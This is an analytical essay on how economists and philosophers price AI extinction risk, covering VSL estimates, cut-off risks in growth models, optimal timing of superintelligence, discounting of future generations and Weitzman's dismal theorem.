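| 10% | $1 million | $690,000 | $2.2 million |
| 15% | $1.5 million | $900,000 | $8.3 million |
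| 50% | $5 million | $1.5 million | No sum is enough |

At a risk of 1 per cent, the simple multiplication is off by only about 5 per cent. The error is larger at higher risks, which is a problem for a race model that uses the same loss D at every level of risk. At 15 per cent, the implied loss per person is about $6 million based on what people would pay to avoid the risk, and $55 million based on what they would accept to bear it. The amount people would pay is the suitable measure if the public has to pay developers to stop, and the amount they would accept is suitable if developers need the public's permission before endangering it.

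Posner similarly argued that most people would want a great deal of money, perhaps many billions of dollars, to take a risk as large as the one-in-six chance of death in Russian roulette. He also argued that very small risks count for less than their size suggests, since people eventually refuse to pay any more for a slightly better safety belt. The philosopher Peter Singer called this "bizarre", though the Crimson's reviewer found it intuitive. Jones's formula does not support Posner's claim about small risks, because the payment for each unit of risk barely changes when the risk is below 1 per cent. People might stop paying attention to a risk when it is small enough.

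Defenders can reply that neither spending calculation depends on extrapolating VSL very far. Jones's full model accounts for each further dollar being harder to give up. That is partly why its recommended spending is 15.8 per cent of GDP in the baseline, compared with 40 per cent in his rough approximation. Shulman and Thornley value a cut in risk of only 0.055 percentage points over ten years, well within the range for which the EPA uses its figure. This is a good defence of using VSL to set safety budgets, but it doesn't cover a race model in which one decision adds 10 or 15 percentage points to everybody's risk of death.

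### Deaths in richer and poorer countries

People with higher incomes pay more for safety. Lashkari cites research finding that a 10 per cent rise in income raises VSL by roughly 5 to 10 per cent. At that rate, VSL in a country with a tenth of US income would be somewhere between $1 million and $3.2 million. Chevalier notes that income per head and VSL are about half as high in Europe as in the United States. The Crimson's reviewer observes that workers in poor countries may accept dangerous jobs out of necessity, and expects many readers to find the resulting valuations repugnant.

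The choice greatly affects the loss from extinction. If VSL were the same multiple of income everywhere as it is in the United States, D for the whole world would be about $13.5 quadrillion instead of $80 quadrillion. The United States, with about 4 per cent of the world's people, would then account for a quarter of the loss.

A defender would say that VSL measures what people are willing to give up for safety, not what their lives are worth. A poor government that used the American figure would have to take money from food or hospitals that its citizens might value more. Jones's results avoid part of the problem because they are shares of GDP, and the same share is right for rich and poor countries if VSL rises in proportion to income. Shulman and Thornley avoid it too, by counting only Americans and treating the lives saved abroad as an additional reason to act. A modeller still needs a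 way to add up the losses of all humanity. A single VSL for everyone would treat deaths equally, but the total would no longer reflect what people would pay.

The evidence on income also casts doubt on Jones's value for θ, the parameter that measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to a person. Jones sets θ at 2, but the studies that Lashkari cites imply a value between 0.3 and 0.8. With θ at 0.5, optimal spending in Jones's baseline rises from 15.8 to about 19 per cent of GDP, so the model still supports a large budget. The lower θ also reduces the compensation that the person above would demand for a 10 per cent risk, from $2.2 million to about $1.25 million, and some finite sum would be enough for any risk short of certain death.

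### A danger that everyone shares

Multiplying VSL by population assumes that extinction is exactly as bad as the same number of separate deaths. Lashkari questions this assumption, and Chevalier looks for evidence in what governments spend on asteroid defence. That spending resembles spending on AI risk because a large enough asteroid could kill everyone and a country that deflects one also protects the rest of the world.

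Chevalier estimates that the United States spent less than $2 billion on planetary defence from 2015 to 2024, including the cost of a 2022 test that changed an asteroid's path. She guesses that the programme halved an annual risk of 2.4 in a million that an asteroid would devastate the country. Over ten years, that saves about 4,000 American lives in expectation. Even if the programme cost $3 billion, the government paid about $0.75 million per expected life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's method implies.

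Using a valuation of $0.75 million in Jones's baseline lowers the product in his zero-spending test from 3 to 0.3, so optimal spending in the model falls from 15.8 per cent of GDP to zero. At this lower valuation, the risk would have to be 5 per cent rather than 1 per cent to justify spending 8.3 per cent of GDP.

Chevalier's figure is only a rough guide. It includes smaller asteroids that could destroy a city but not the country, and leaving them out raises the price to about $1.2 million a life. She also notes that the price would be higher if later spending achieved less than earlier spending, or if the 2022 test went better than planners had expected. These adjustments would probably narrow the gap but not close it.

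Low spending may reflect poor understanding rather than a low valuation. Chevalier suggests that the public struggles to judge very unlikely events, and Posner said they are "too weird for most people to take seriously". In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, only 9 per cent of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. Government spending does not consistently follow the official VSL for other risks either, according to *The value of a statistical life is not a good metric*, another forum post.

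Shulman and Thornley think ordinary VSL may be too low for a global catastrophe. The EPA and the UK Treasury have each recommended a higher figure for deaths from cancer than for accidental deaths, because dying of cancer tends to be more unpleasant. Shulman and Thornley would extend this reasoning to deaths from nuclear winter or an engineered plague. The argument supports a higher price for a painful catastrophe, but it is weaker for an extinction that is quick and unexpected.

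Because countries share the danger, each also has a reason to let others pay to reduce it. Shulman and Thornley consider a $1 trillion programme that would reduce the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious assumptions, it would cost the United States more than it was worth to that country alone, but a group of countries could all gain by splitting the cost. Jones models a single representative person, who has no rivals and cannot wait for somebody else to act. Chevalier expects real governments to wait for each other, and warns that if the United States restrained its own AI development, countries with more to gain from quick economic benefits might respond by taking greater risks.

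## Pricing extinction against the gains from economic growth

Economists can also compare extinction with the extra income AI might bring. They ask how large a risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth, or how much consumption it should give up to remove the risk. The answer to the first question is a cut-off risk, the level at which a social planner is indifferent between building the AI and doing without it.

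A cut-off risk also gives the ratio of D to V. Let U₀ be the value of the future without AI and U₁ its value with AI that works. The planner is indifferent when (1 − p) × U₁ equals U₀. Since V is U₁ − U₀ and D is U₀, the cut-off is V ÷ (V + D), the same formula as the break-even risk in the two-sided race. Here V is society's gain from having the AI, whereas in a race it is one competitor's gain from being first.

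### A ceiling on wellbeing

Most of these models measure wellbeing with a formula called constant relative risk aversion. A person who consumes c in a year has a utility, or level of wellbeing, of

u(c) = ū + c^(1−θ) ÷ (1 − θ)

or ū + ln c if θ is 1. The number θ, which also appears in Jones's model of safety spending, is called the coefficient of relative risk aversion. The higher it is, the less a person will stake for a chance of extra consumption. Non-existence has a utility of zero, so the constant ū determines how much better life is than no life at all.

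If θ is 1 or less, utility rises without limit as people get richer. If θ is above 1, it never exceeds ū. To see the difference, let today's consumption be 1 and today's utility 6. Utility is then 6 + ln c if θ is 1, and 7 − 1/c if θ is 2. Suppose that AI will either multiply everyone's consumption for good or kill everyone, and that nothing changes without it. The highest acceptable risk is 1 − 6 ÷ u(c):

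| Consumption if AI works | Cut-off, θ = 1 | Cut-off, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 10% | 8% |
| 10 times | 28% | 13% |
| 1,000 times | 54% | 14% |
| Infinite | Any risk short of certainty | 14% |

When θ is 1, each tenfold rise in consumption adds 2.3 to utility. When θ is 2, even an unlimited rise in consumption would add at most 1 to people's current utility of 6, so no economic gain justifies an extinction risk above one in seven.

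### How long to run a dangerous AI

Two years before his paper on safety spending, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, used this formula to ask when a planner should stop developing AI. In his simple model, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year for as long as it runs, with a 1 per cent hazard of extinction each year. Growth stops when the AI is switched off. Another year is worth the risk as long as

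v(c) < g ÷ λ

where g is the growth rate, λ is the hazard rate and v(c) is the value of a year of life, in multiples of a year's consumption. Jones puts v at 6 today, because a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million implies about $250,000 for each remaining year, and consumption per person is about $40,000.

With g ÷ λ at 10, the planner stops when v reaches 10. If θ is 1, that takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and the chance of extinction is one in three. If θ is 2, it takes four and a half years, consumption rises by 57 per cent and the chance of extinction is 4 per cent. At a hazard of 2 per cent a year, g ÷ λ is 5, and the planner never switches the AI on. Jones says he made up both hazard rates for illustration.

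A single cut-off for humanity hides the fact that rich and poor people would choose differently. With θ at 2 and a hazard of 1 per cent, somebody with half the average consumption would want to run the AI for about 11 years, while somebody with twice the average would never start it.

Jones's second model replaces the yearly hazard with a one-off risk at the moment of adoption. If humanity survives, consumption grows by 10 per cent a year instead of the usual 2 per cent, or becomes infinite at once. AI may also halve the death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The cut-off risks are:

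| θ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

In terms of D and V, a cut-off of 35 per cent means extinction is about twice as bad as AI is good, and a cut-off of 1.9 per cent means it is about 50 times as bad. At a θ of 1 or below, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and prefers values above 1, which are common in macroeconomics. However, the studies of income and VSL that Lashkari cites against Jones's later paper imply a θ below 1.

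Longer lives raise the cut-off so much because they have no ceiling. Jones says they are "in the same units" as extinction risk, since both change how long people live. In his model, the discount rate and the death rate together reduce the weight of the future by 2 per cent a year. Halving the death rate lowers this to 1.5 per cent, which makes a life of constant quality worth a third more. A planner would accept a 25 per cent risk of extinction for that gain alone.

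The comparison assumes that medicine without AI would never lengthen lives. If ordinary research could also halve the death rate within a few decades, AI would only bring the improvement forward, and the cut-off would be lower. Jones also keeps the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster, and his planner counts the extra people as a benefit.

Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the cut-off. With θ at 2 and infinite consumption, the cut-off falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent, because ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the ceiling on utility and extinction would deprive them of everything after that. When longer lives are included, it rises from 30 to 91 per cent.

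### When a planner would refuse to build AI

Jones's one-off gamble leaves out the possibility that AI works well for decades and then turns dangerous. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, include it. They consider transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people, and they expect growth to explode only if such an AI also takes over the main decisions from humans. Their probability of doom is

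p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

where p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, p₂ that it then takes over, p₃ that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start, and p₄ that its goals are good at first but it can't correct them when circumstances change. A good outcome is called cornucopia. Without a takeover, consumption grows by 1.75 per cent a year.

Growiec and Prettner prefer a θ of 1.5. With a discount rate of 3 per cent and growth of 30 per cent a year in cornucopia, a planner should accept the following:

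| | θ = 1 | θ = 1.5 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest chance of extinction at takeover | 45% | 0.28% | 0.001% |
| Earliest date for certain extinction | 42 years | 196 years | 379 years |

The planner can accept certain extinction after 196 years only because of discounting. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, everything after that date makes up about 0.3 per cent of the value of an endless future.

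In some cases the planner would not build the technology at all. If the hazard of extinction rises with the logarithm of consumption, a planner with a θ of 1.5 or 2 refuses unless consumption has almost no effect on the hazard. With a θ of 2, a 0.003 per cent chance of immediate extinction is enough for the planner to refuse at every growth rate and discount rate that Growiec and Prettner tried. Even with a θ of 0.7, a very patient planner rejects an AI that is certain to end humanity on some date, however distant, because ordinary growth without that AI has infinite value.

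Growiec and Prettner then suppose that nobody can stop AI and ask what people would pay to make it safe. They use a method called equivalent variation, which finds the fraction of consumption that a person in a safe cornucopia could keep and be only as well off as in the risky world. If θ is 1, keeping a fraction EV of consumption changes utility by ln(EV) in every year, which has a present value of ln(EV) ÷ ρ, where ρ is the discount rate. Setting this equal to the welfare lost through the risk gives

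EV = e^(−ρ × (W_safe − W_risky))

where W is the present value of wellbeing. People would give up the rest, 1 − EV. To remove a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction, they would sacrifice about 70 per cent of consumption every year at the lowest growth rate and highest discount rate considered, and 87.5 per cent at 30 per cent growth and a 3 per cent discount rate. Growiec and Prettner conclude that current spending on AI safety is far too low.

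The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, because it begins at the takeover and comes out of consumption that grows by 30 per cent a year. People who gave up 87.5 per cent would be back at today's standard of living in about seven years. The figure also applies only to removing the whole risk for ever. It does not measure how much any actual programme could reduce the risk, which Jones had to assume in his paper on safety spending.

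They overstate their case when they say that people would pay at least 10 per cent of consumption even at the very low p(doom) of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who rejects most warnings of extinction. That calculation sets p₃ and p₄ at 1 per cent each but assumes that the AI is certain to arrive and take over, so the total risk is about 2 per cent, far above the estimate of below 0.01 per cent that they attribute to LeCun. By their formula, removing an immediate risk of 0.01 per cent is worth about 0.2 per cent of consumption at 30 per cent growth and a 3 per cent discount rate.

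### The zero point and the alternative to AI

Jones accepts a risk of several per cent when θ is 2, while Growiec and Prettner accept only 0.28 per cent at a lower θ and with faster growth. Their results differ mainly because they set the zero point, the consumption at which life is no better than non-existence, at different levels.

Growiec and Prettner set wellbeing at zero when consumption is at a minimum for subsistence, and their results imply that people today consume 47,000 times that minimum. For an American who consumes $56,000 a year, the minimum would be about $1.20 a year, far too little to live on. With θ at 1.5, people already have 99.5 per cent of the highest possible wellbeing, so growth can add almost nothing. A year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. If Jones's value replaces theirs and their other assumptions stay the same,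 the cut-off rises from 0.28 per cent to about 16 per cent.

Jones's choice fits what Americans pay for safety, but with θ at 2, it implies that life is worse than nothing for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the US average, or about $5,700 a year. Many people live on less than that, and few of them would agree. It is hard to fit a single formula to both what rich people pay for safety and poor people's evident wish to go on living.

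The zero point matters less for willingness to pay when θ is 1. Moving it to Jones's value reduces the 87.5 per cent sacrifice to about 80 per cent. The case for spending heavily on safety therefore holds up better than the claim that a planner should reject any risk above 0.28 per cent.

A modeller also has to decide what happens if nobody builds the AI. In Jones's simple model the alternative is stagnation, and in his second model it is growth of 2 per cent a year. Varying both choices in the second model, with θ at 2, AI growth of 10 per cent and no longer lives, gives these cut-offs:

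| Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Alternative: 2% growth | Alternative: stagnation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.7% | 22% |
| 6 | 4.9% | 12% |
| 12 | 2.6% | 6.5% |

Ordinary growth lowers the cut-off because people would get richer even without AI. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds growth of 2 per cent to Jones's simple model for the years when the AI is off. In one case this shortens the optimal time to run the AI from 37 to 15 years, and in another the planner no longer switches it on.

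A world without advanced AI may still face risks of extinction, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. If these add up to 0.1 per cent a year and a well-behaved AI would remove them, Growiec and Prettner's cut-off would rise from 0.28 to about 3.5 per cent. They accept that AI could reduce such risks but think it might also increase them, and they expect the risk from AI to be several orders of magnitude greater than these others.

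### Growth as a route to safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) focus on other dangers in *Existential Risk and Growth*, and argue that faster technological progress can make humanity's long-term survival more likely. They begin with what they call state risk, a hazard that depends on the current level of technology. If that hazard never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain eventually, whatever the speed of progress. If it does eventually fall, doubling the speed of progress halves the time humanity spends at each dangerous level of technology. Stopping progress would be fatal in the long run, because the hazard would stay at its current level forever.

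Trammell and Aschenbrenner also explain why the hazard might fall. In their main model, each advance raises potential consumption and makes the world more dangerous, but a planner can give up some consumption to reduce the danger. Poor societies accept the danger because they badly need the income. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so the planner gives up more consumption for safety. The hazard rises and then falls, as pollution does in some models of economic development, and they call this pattern an existential risk Kuznets curve.

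In this model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if θ is above 1. At lower values, people's desire for more consumption never weakens enough, so the hazard falls too slowly or not at all. The ceiling on wellbeing that made Jones's planner reject most gambles on AI also leads this planner to spend heavily on safety.

With θ at 1.5 and a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year today, humanity has a 65 per cent chance of long-term survival. A sudden jump of ten years' progress raises that by 0.7 percentage points, because it skips a decade of danger. The gain is small compared with the risks that race models assign to AI. If the jump carried a one-off extinction risk of more than about 1.1 per cent, it would make survival less likely.

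A transition risk is a one-off danger that comes from developing a technology rather than living with it. Jones and most race models treat AI as a transition risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that speed then has no clear effect on total risk. If each new technology is a separate gamble, faster progress brings the same gambles forward without changing the odds, while stopping avoids those that remain. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) still conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero, and they criticise models that treat stagnation as safe. This is a good reason not to assume that a world without AI is riskless, but it doesn't show that a particular dangerous system is worth building quickly.

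### Deaths during a delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that waiting has a more immediate downside. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might be able to cure disease and ageing. He therefore compares developing one to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He counts only people alive today and leaves future generations for later work.

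His simplest calculation uses years of life instead of money. People have an average of about 40 years left to live. If AI kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. If p is the risk of extinction, launching the AI lengthens the average life when (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any p below 97 per cent. If the AI added only 20 years, the cut-off would be 33 per cent.

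The 97 per cent cut-off depends on counting a year in the distant future as much as next year. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, it falls to about 44 per cent. Bostrom also notes that people may care less about the thirteenth century of their lives than about the next decade. Few people would risk all their remaining years on a coin toss for the chance to double them.

A planner could also launch later, after more safety research. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show the best delay for different starting risks. If research reduces the risk by a tenth each year and future years are not discounted, the planner should wait about nine years when the risk starts at 50 per cent, but only eight months when it starts at 20 per cent. In both cases the planner launches when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. Below that level, another year of research would save fewer people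 than would die while waiting. Bostrom often favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

These delays are probably too short, even for someone who cares only about people alive today. In the basic model, everybody has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, which matches a life expectancy of 40 years. But the actual death rate, 170,000 people a day, is less than 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year, because most people are young or middle-aged. At that rate, the planner would wait until the risk had fallen to about 6 per cent, or somewhat more as today's population aged.

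Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom says that a full judgement would need considerations he leaves out. The largest is the loss of everyone who might live after us, which would lower the acceptable risk considerably if it counted in full. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier forum post, found that risks of a few per cent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity as a whole, but that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept more.

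The planners in these models have no rivals. Jones's planner can switch off the AI after four and a half years, and Bostrom's can wait nine years for safety research, without anyone else going ahead in the meantime. A racing state or company might agree with either planner about when to stop and still carry on. Growiec and Prettner note that the real decision will probably fall to a few political leaders and company heads, who may be unusually willing to take risks or may feel that competition forces them to. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie 2026), a draft, adds rivals to the trade-off between growth and risk. In its model, competitors who get richer by racing eventually stop, but the equilibrium is often still worse than what a planner would choose.

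## Future generations and losses without an upper limit

Most of the dollar figures for D in the earlier sections count only people alive today. If everyone who might live later counts as well, extinction could be more than a million times worse, and on some assumptions the loss has no upper limit.

### The last one per cent

The philosopher Derek Parfit made the best-known case for counting future people in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he thought most people would say the opposite. The Earth should stay habitable for at least a billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so if the survivors recovered, nearly all of human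 history could still be to come.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Nick Bostrom estimated how much life the future could hold, without forecasting how much it will. If Earth supports a billion people at a time for a billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10^16 (10 quadrillion) lives. Settling space would allow at least 10^34 years of human life, and minds that run on computers could have at least 10^54 years of experience.

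Even the smallest of these estimates, 10^16 future lives, supports Parfit. With 8 billion people alive, a war that kills 99 per cent of them kills 7.92 billion. Killing everyone else adds 80 million deaths and prevents the 10^16 future lives, a loss more than a million times as large as the first. If only living people count, the added loss is one ninety-ninth of the first.

The choice also affects which dangers deserve the most attention. Shulman and Thornley cite Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which include a 10 per cent risk of existential catastrophe from AI and a 5 per cent risk of full-scale nuclear war. They assume that such a war would kill at least 5 billion people, so for people alive today, the risk from AI is about twice the risk from nuclear war. But Ord puts the chance that nuclear war permanently destroys humanity's prospects at 0.1 per cent, which makes AI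 100 times as dangerous by that measure.

People's answers to Parfit's question change readily with how the question is put. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23 per cent of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 per cent when people were asked to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when they were asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

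### Discounting across generations

A constant discount rate removes most of this future. Bostrom's 10^16 lives, spread evenly over a billion years, come to 10 million new lives a year. At a discount rate r, they are worth as much as 10 million ÷ r lives today:

| Discount rate | Equivalent lives today | Price at $10 million a life | Share from after the first century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 quadrillion | $100 million quadrillion | Almost all |
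| 0.1% | 10 billion | $100 quadrillion | 90% |
| 1% | 1 billion | $10 quadrillion | 37% |
| 3% | 333 million | $3.3 quadrillion | 5% |
| 5% | 200 million | $2 quadrillion | 0.8% |

At the same price per life, the 8 billion people alive today are valued at $80 quadrillion. At a discount rate of 1 per cent or more, a billion years of future people add less to D than the present generation does. Bostrom's population is small, however. If today's rate of about 130 million births a year continued, every figure for future people would be about 13 times as high, and they would add more to D than the present generation at 1 per cent but not at 3 per cent.

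Economists often build the discount rate from two parts:

r = δ + θg

Here g is the growth rate of consumption and θ is the coefficient of relative risk aversion from the previous section. The term θg reflects that an extra dollar adds less to the wellbeing of richer people. That is a reason to discount money but not lives, since a death is no less bad when the victim is rich. If VSL keeps pace with incomes that grow by 2 per cent a year, a 3 per cent discount rate on money reduces the present value of future lives by only about 1 per cent a year.

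The other part, δ, is pure time preference, which gives people less weight only because they live later. The economist Frank Ramsey called this "ethically indefensible" in 1928. Many economists who agree with him still discount for the chance that humanity won't survive to enjoy the benefit. The *Stern Review*, a 2006 British government report on climate change, used a rate of 0.1 per cent a year for this reason, which implies a nearly 10 per cent chance of extinction per century.

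Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020) defend this approach in *Fundamental utilitarianism and intergenerational equity with extinction discounting*. They imagine someone who must choose a policy without knowing which person they will be. The wellbeing of everyone who comes to exist has equal weight, and later generations count for less only because they are less likely to exist. The method works only if the chance of survival falls fast enough to keep the expected number of people finite.

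A discount for extinction can give the same result as ordinary discounting. At a constant hazard of 1 per cent a year, the expected future is a billion lives, as in the 1 per cent row of the table. But a hazard is a forecast, and it can change over time. If it stays at 1 per cent for a century and then falls to one in a million a year, humanity has a 37 per cent chance of surviving the century, and the expected number of future lives is about 3.7 trillion, thousands of times more than under the constant hazard. If Trammell and Aschenbrenner are right that rich societies eventually make themselves safe, today's hazard is a poor guide to how much weight the distant future should have. The hazard must also exclude the catastrophe that D prices, because a race model already counts that risk in p.

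### What the person-affecting view leaves

On the strict person-affecting view, people who never exist lose nothing, so the calculation should not count them, whatever the discount rate. That leaves only the loss to people alive now, which is $25 quadrillion to $80 quadrillion by the earlier methods, less than a millionth of the undiscounted total in the table.

The living may also lose more than their own remaining years. Many people care whether their grandchildren will have children, or whether anyone will finish their life's work. These concerns can count on the person-affecting view because living people hold them. Including them would raise D by the amount the living would pay to protect the future.

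Parfit's book also describes the most serious difficulty for this view, which he called the non-identity problem. A policy that uses up natural resources changes whom people meet and when they have children, so after a few generations, nobody alive would have existed under a more careful policy. If their lives are hard but worth living, the wasteful policy has made none of them worse off, even though the policy seems plainly wrong. A strict person-affecting view also has trouble explaining why it would be bad to create a child whose life was certain to contain only suffering.

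These problems give some reason to doubt the strict view, but they don't show that every missing happy life is a loss. Someone can believe that we should avoid creating miserable lives and should leave good conditions for any future people, without believing that we must ensure future people exist.

### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman arrived at an unlimited loss without counting unborn lives. He asked how much consumption society should give up now to secure one more unit of consumption about two centuries from now. His "dismal theorem" implies that the answer is infinite under some kinds of uncertainty.

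Suppose that the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve whose spread economists have to estimate from past data. Allowing for errors in that estimate turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution. The two look alike in the middle, but the Student-t has fat tails, so the probability of an outcome falls much more slowly as the outcome gets worse. With 11 observations, the chance of a result ten units of spread below the average is about 1 in 1.3 million, compared with about 1 in 10^23 for the bell curve. More data makes the tail less fat but can't make it thin, because the worst disasters are too rare to appear in any sample.

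The poorer people become, the more an extra unit of consumption is worth to them. If θ is 2, it is worth 100 times as much at a tenth of today's consumption and 10,000 times as much at a hundredth. Economists call this value marginal utility, and in the standard formula it rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.

Weitzman's answer comes from multiplying the probability of each possible outcome by its marginal utility and adding up the results. Marginal utility rises 100-fold with each tenfold fall in consumption. If each such fall were one-fiftieth as likely as the one before, each would add twice as much to the total as the last, and the total would grow without limit. If each were one two-hundredth as likely, each would add half as much, and the total would be finite. Under Weitzman's assumptions, the total is always infinite, because each further fall eventually becomes almost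 as likely as the one before. A higher discount rate doesn't change this, because it only multiplies the infinite total by a smaller fixed fraction.

### A value for civilisation

To get a finite answer, Weitzman put a floor under consumption, below which people die. He tied the floor to something like a VSL for civilisation, which is the rate at which society would trade consumption for a lower chance of its own destruction. Let m be this value as a multiple of consumption per person. With θ at 2, the floor is 1 ÷ (1 + m) of today's consumption, and the most that society would give up to remove a risk p of total catastrophe is

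mp ÷ (1 + mp)

This formula has the same form as the earlier one for what one person would pay to avoid a risk of death. In Weitzman's example, the risk is 0.5 per cent and m is 1,000, so society would give up about 83 per cent of its consumption. That share falls to 33 per cent if m is 100, roughly what ordinary VSL estimates imply, and rises to 98 per cent if m is 10,000. Weitzman thought that m for civilisation was presumably much higher than 100, and that nobody could hope to know it to better than a factor of ten.

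The climate economist William Nordhaus concluded in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem applies only under limited conditions. In a later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he objected to the assumption that marginal utility has no limit. A society with Weitzman's preferences and no floor would pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000. If marginal utility has a limit, the total is finite however fat the tail. A forecast with thin tails can then justify more spending than one with fat tails, because it may give more probability to moderately bad outcomes.

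Nordhaus also showed that fat tails alone do not produce an infinite result in a simpler model, where the tail applies to consumption itself and not to its logarithm. He estimated how fat the tail might be from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He concluded that an infinite result would need a θ of at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe, though his estimate for the very worst declines would lower that threshold to about 3.4. These data are useful evidence about wars and depressions, but they can't include extinction. Every country in them had survivors and a world outside that could trade with it or send aid.

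His most useful objection for policy is that Weitzman's theorem contains no policies. If nobody can stop the worst asteroids, the infinite loss they might cause is the same whatever a government does, so it should not affect which policy the government chooses. Shared losses cancel in Tan's race model for a similar reason.

Weitzman had replied to the first critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He accepted that real societies would not pay an infinite amount, but argued that removing the infinity leaves a number that depends heavily on how the modeller removed it. The range from 33 to 98 per cent illustrates his point. He wanted economists to keep using cost-benefit analysis, but to test many assumptions about the extremes and tell policymakers when the answer was fragile. By the time of *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), Nordhaus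 had concluded that there was no universal rule for when such analysis should apply, which is fairly close to Weitzman's position.

Both economists mention AI only in passing. Weitzman lists "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen risks that might rival climate change, though he thought climate change more critical, perhaps from "little more than raw intuition". He worried less about asteroids because astronomers know their orbits and past collisions. Advanced AI has no comparable record, so the same reasoning would group it with climate change rather than with asteroids.

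Weitzman's floor is less arbitrary for extinction than for climate damage, though, because consumption can't fall any further once everyone is dead. A 10 per cent risk of extinction is not a remote tail event, so the theorem adds little to the case for taking AI risk seriously. But anyone choosing D faces the same difficulty that Weitzman had in choosing m.

### Several catastrophes at once

Even a finite D may depend on which other disasters society is trying to prevent. In *Averting Catastrophes: The Strange Economics of Scylla and Charybdis* (2015), Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck show that it can be worth averting any one of several catastrophes on its own but not all of them.

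If a society would permanently give up 50 per cent of its consumption to avert either of two unrelated catastrophes alone, and averting each costs 40 per cent, separate cost-benefit tests would approve both projects. But paying for both would leave only 36 per cent of consumption (0.6 × 0.6), so the second project must be assessed for a society that the first has already made much poorer.

Martin and Pindyck's method makes this exact. When θ is 2, the benefit of averting a catastrophe is w ÷ (1 − w), where w is the share of consumption that society would give up to avert it. The cost of doing so is k ÷ (1 − k), where k is the share it actually has to give up. Benefits add, while costs multiply, so the best set of projects is the one with the highest value of

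(1 + sum of the benefits) ÷ (product of 1 + each cost)

In the example, each benefit is 1 and each cost is 0.67. Doing nothing scores 1, averting one catastrophe scores 1.2 and averting both scores 1.08. After averting one, society would give up at most a third of its remaining consumption to avert the other, but doing so costs 40 per cent.

The problem matters little for cheap measures but a great deal for estimates like Weitzman's 83 per cent or Growiec and Prettner's 87.5 per cent, because society can't pay that much for AI safety and a similar amount for protection from pandemics. Other dangers also reduce the value of survival. If humanity has an even chance of dying out from something else soon afterwards, preventing an AI catastrophe saves only about half of the future that D is supposed to measure.

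### What an infinite loss does to a decision

If a modeller puts an infinite D into the two-country game from the first section, going fast has an expected payoff of minus infinity. So does careful development, if it carries even a one-in-a-billion risk, and so does banning AI altogether, since other causes of extinction would remain. All the options are equally bad, so the model gives no basis for choosing a one-in-a-billion risk over a 10 per cent risk.

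The modeller could instead compare probabilities of extinction first and consider the prize only when those probabilities are equal. A country would then give up the entire prize even to reduce the risk from 10 per cent to 9.9999999 per cent. Nobody can estimate the effects of a policy that precisely, so errors in the estimates would often determine the choice. The rule still wouldn't end the race in that game. Once one country goes fast, the risk is 10 per cent whatever the other does, so the other would go fast too because of the prize.

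A very large finite loss has almost the same effect. Bostrom points out that with 10^16 lives at stake, reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives.

### Fanaticism and a limit on value

Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if it always ranks some tiny chance of a vast enough benefit above a large benefit that is certain. Bostrom estimates that a future with minds running on computers could contain the equivalent of about 10^52 lives of a hundred years. A plan with a 1 in 10^40 chance of bringing about that future would be worth about 10^12 lives on average. A planner who maximises the expected number of lives would choose it over a plan certain to save a billion people from a disaster that humanity would survive anyway.

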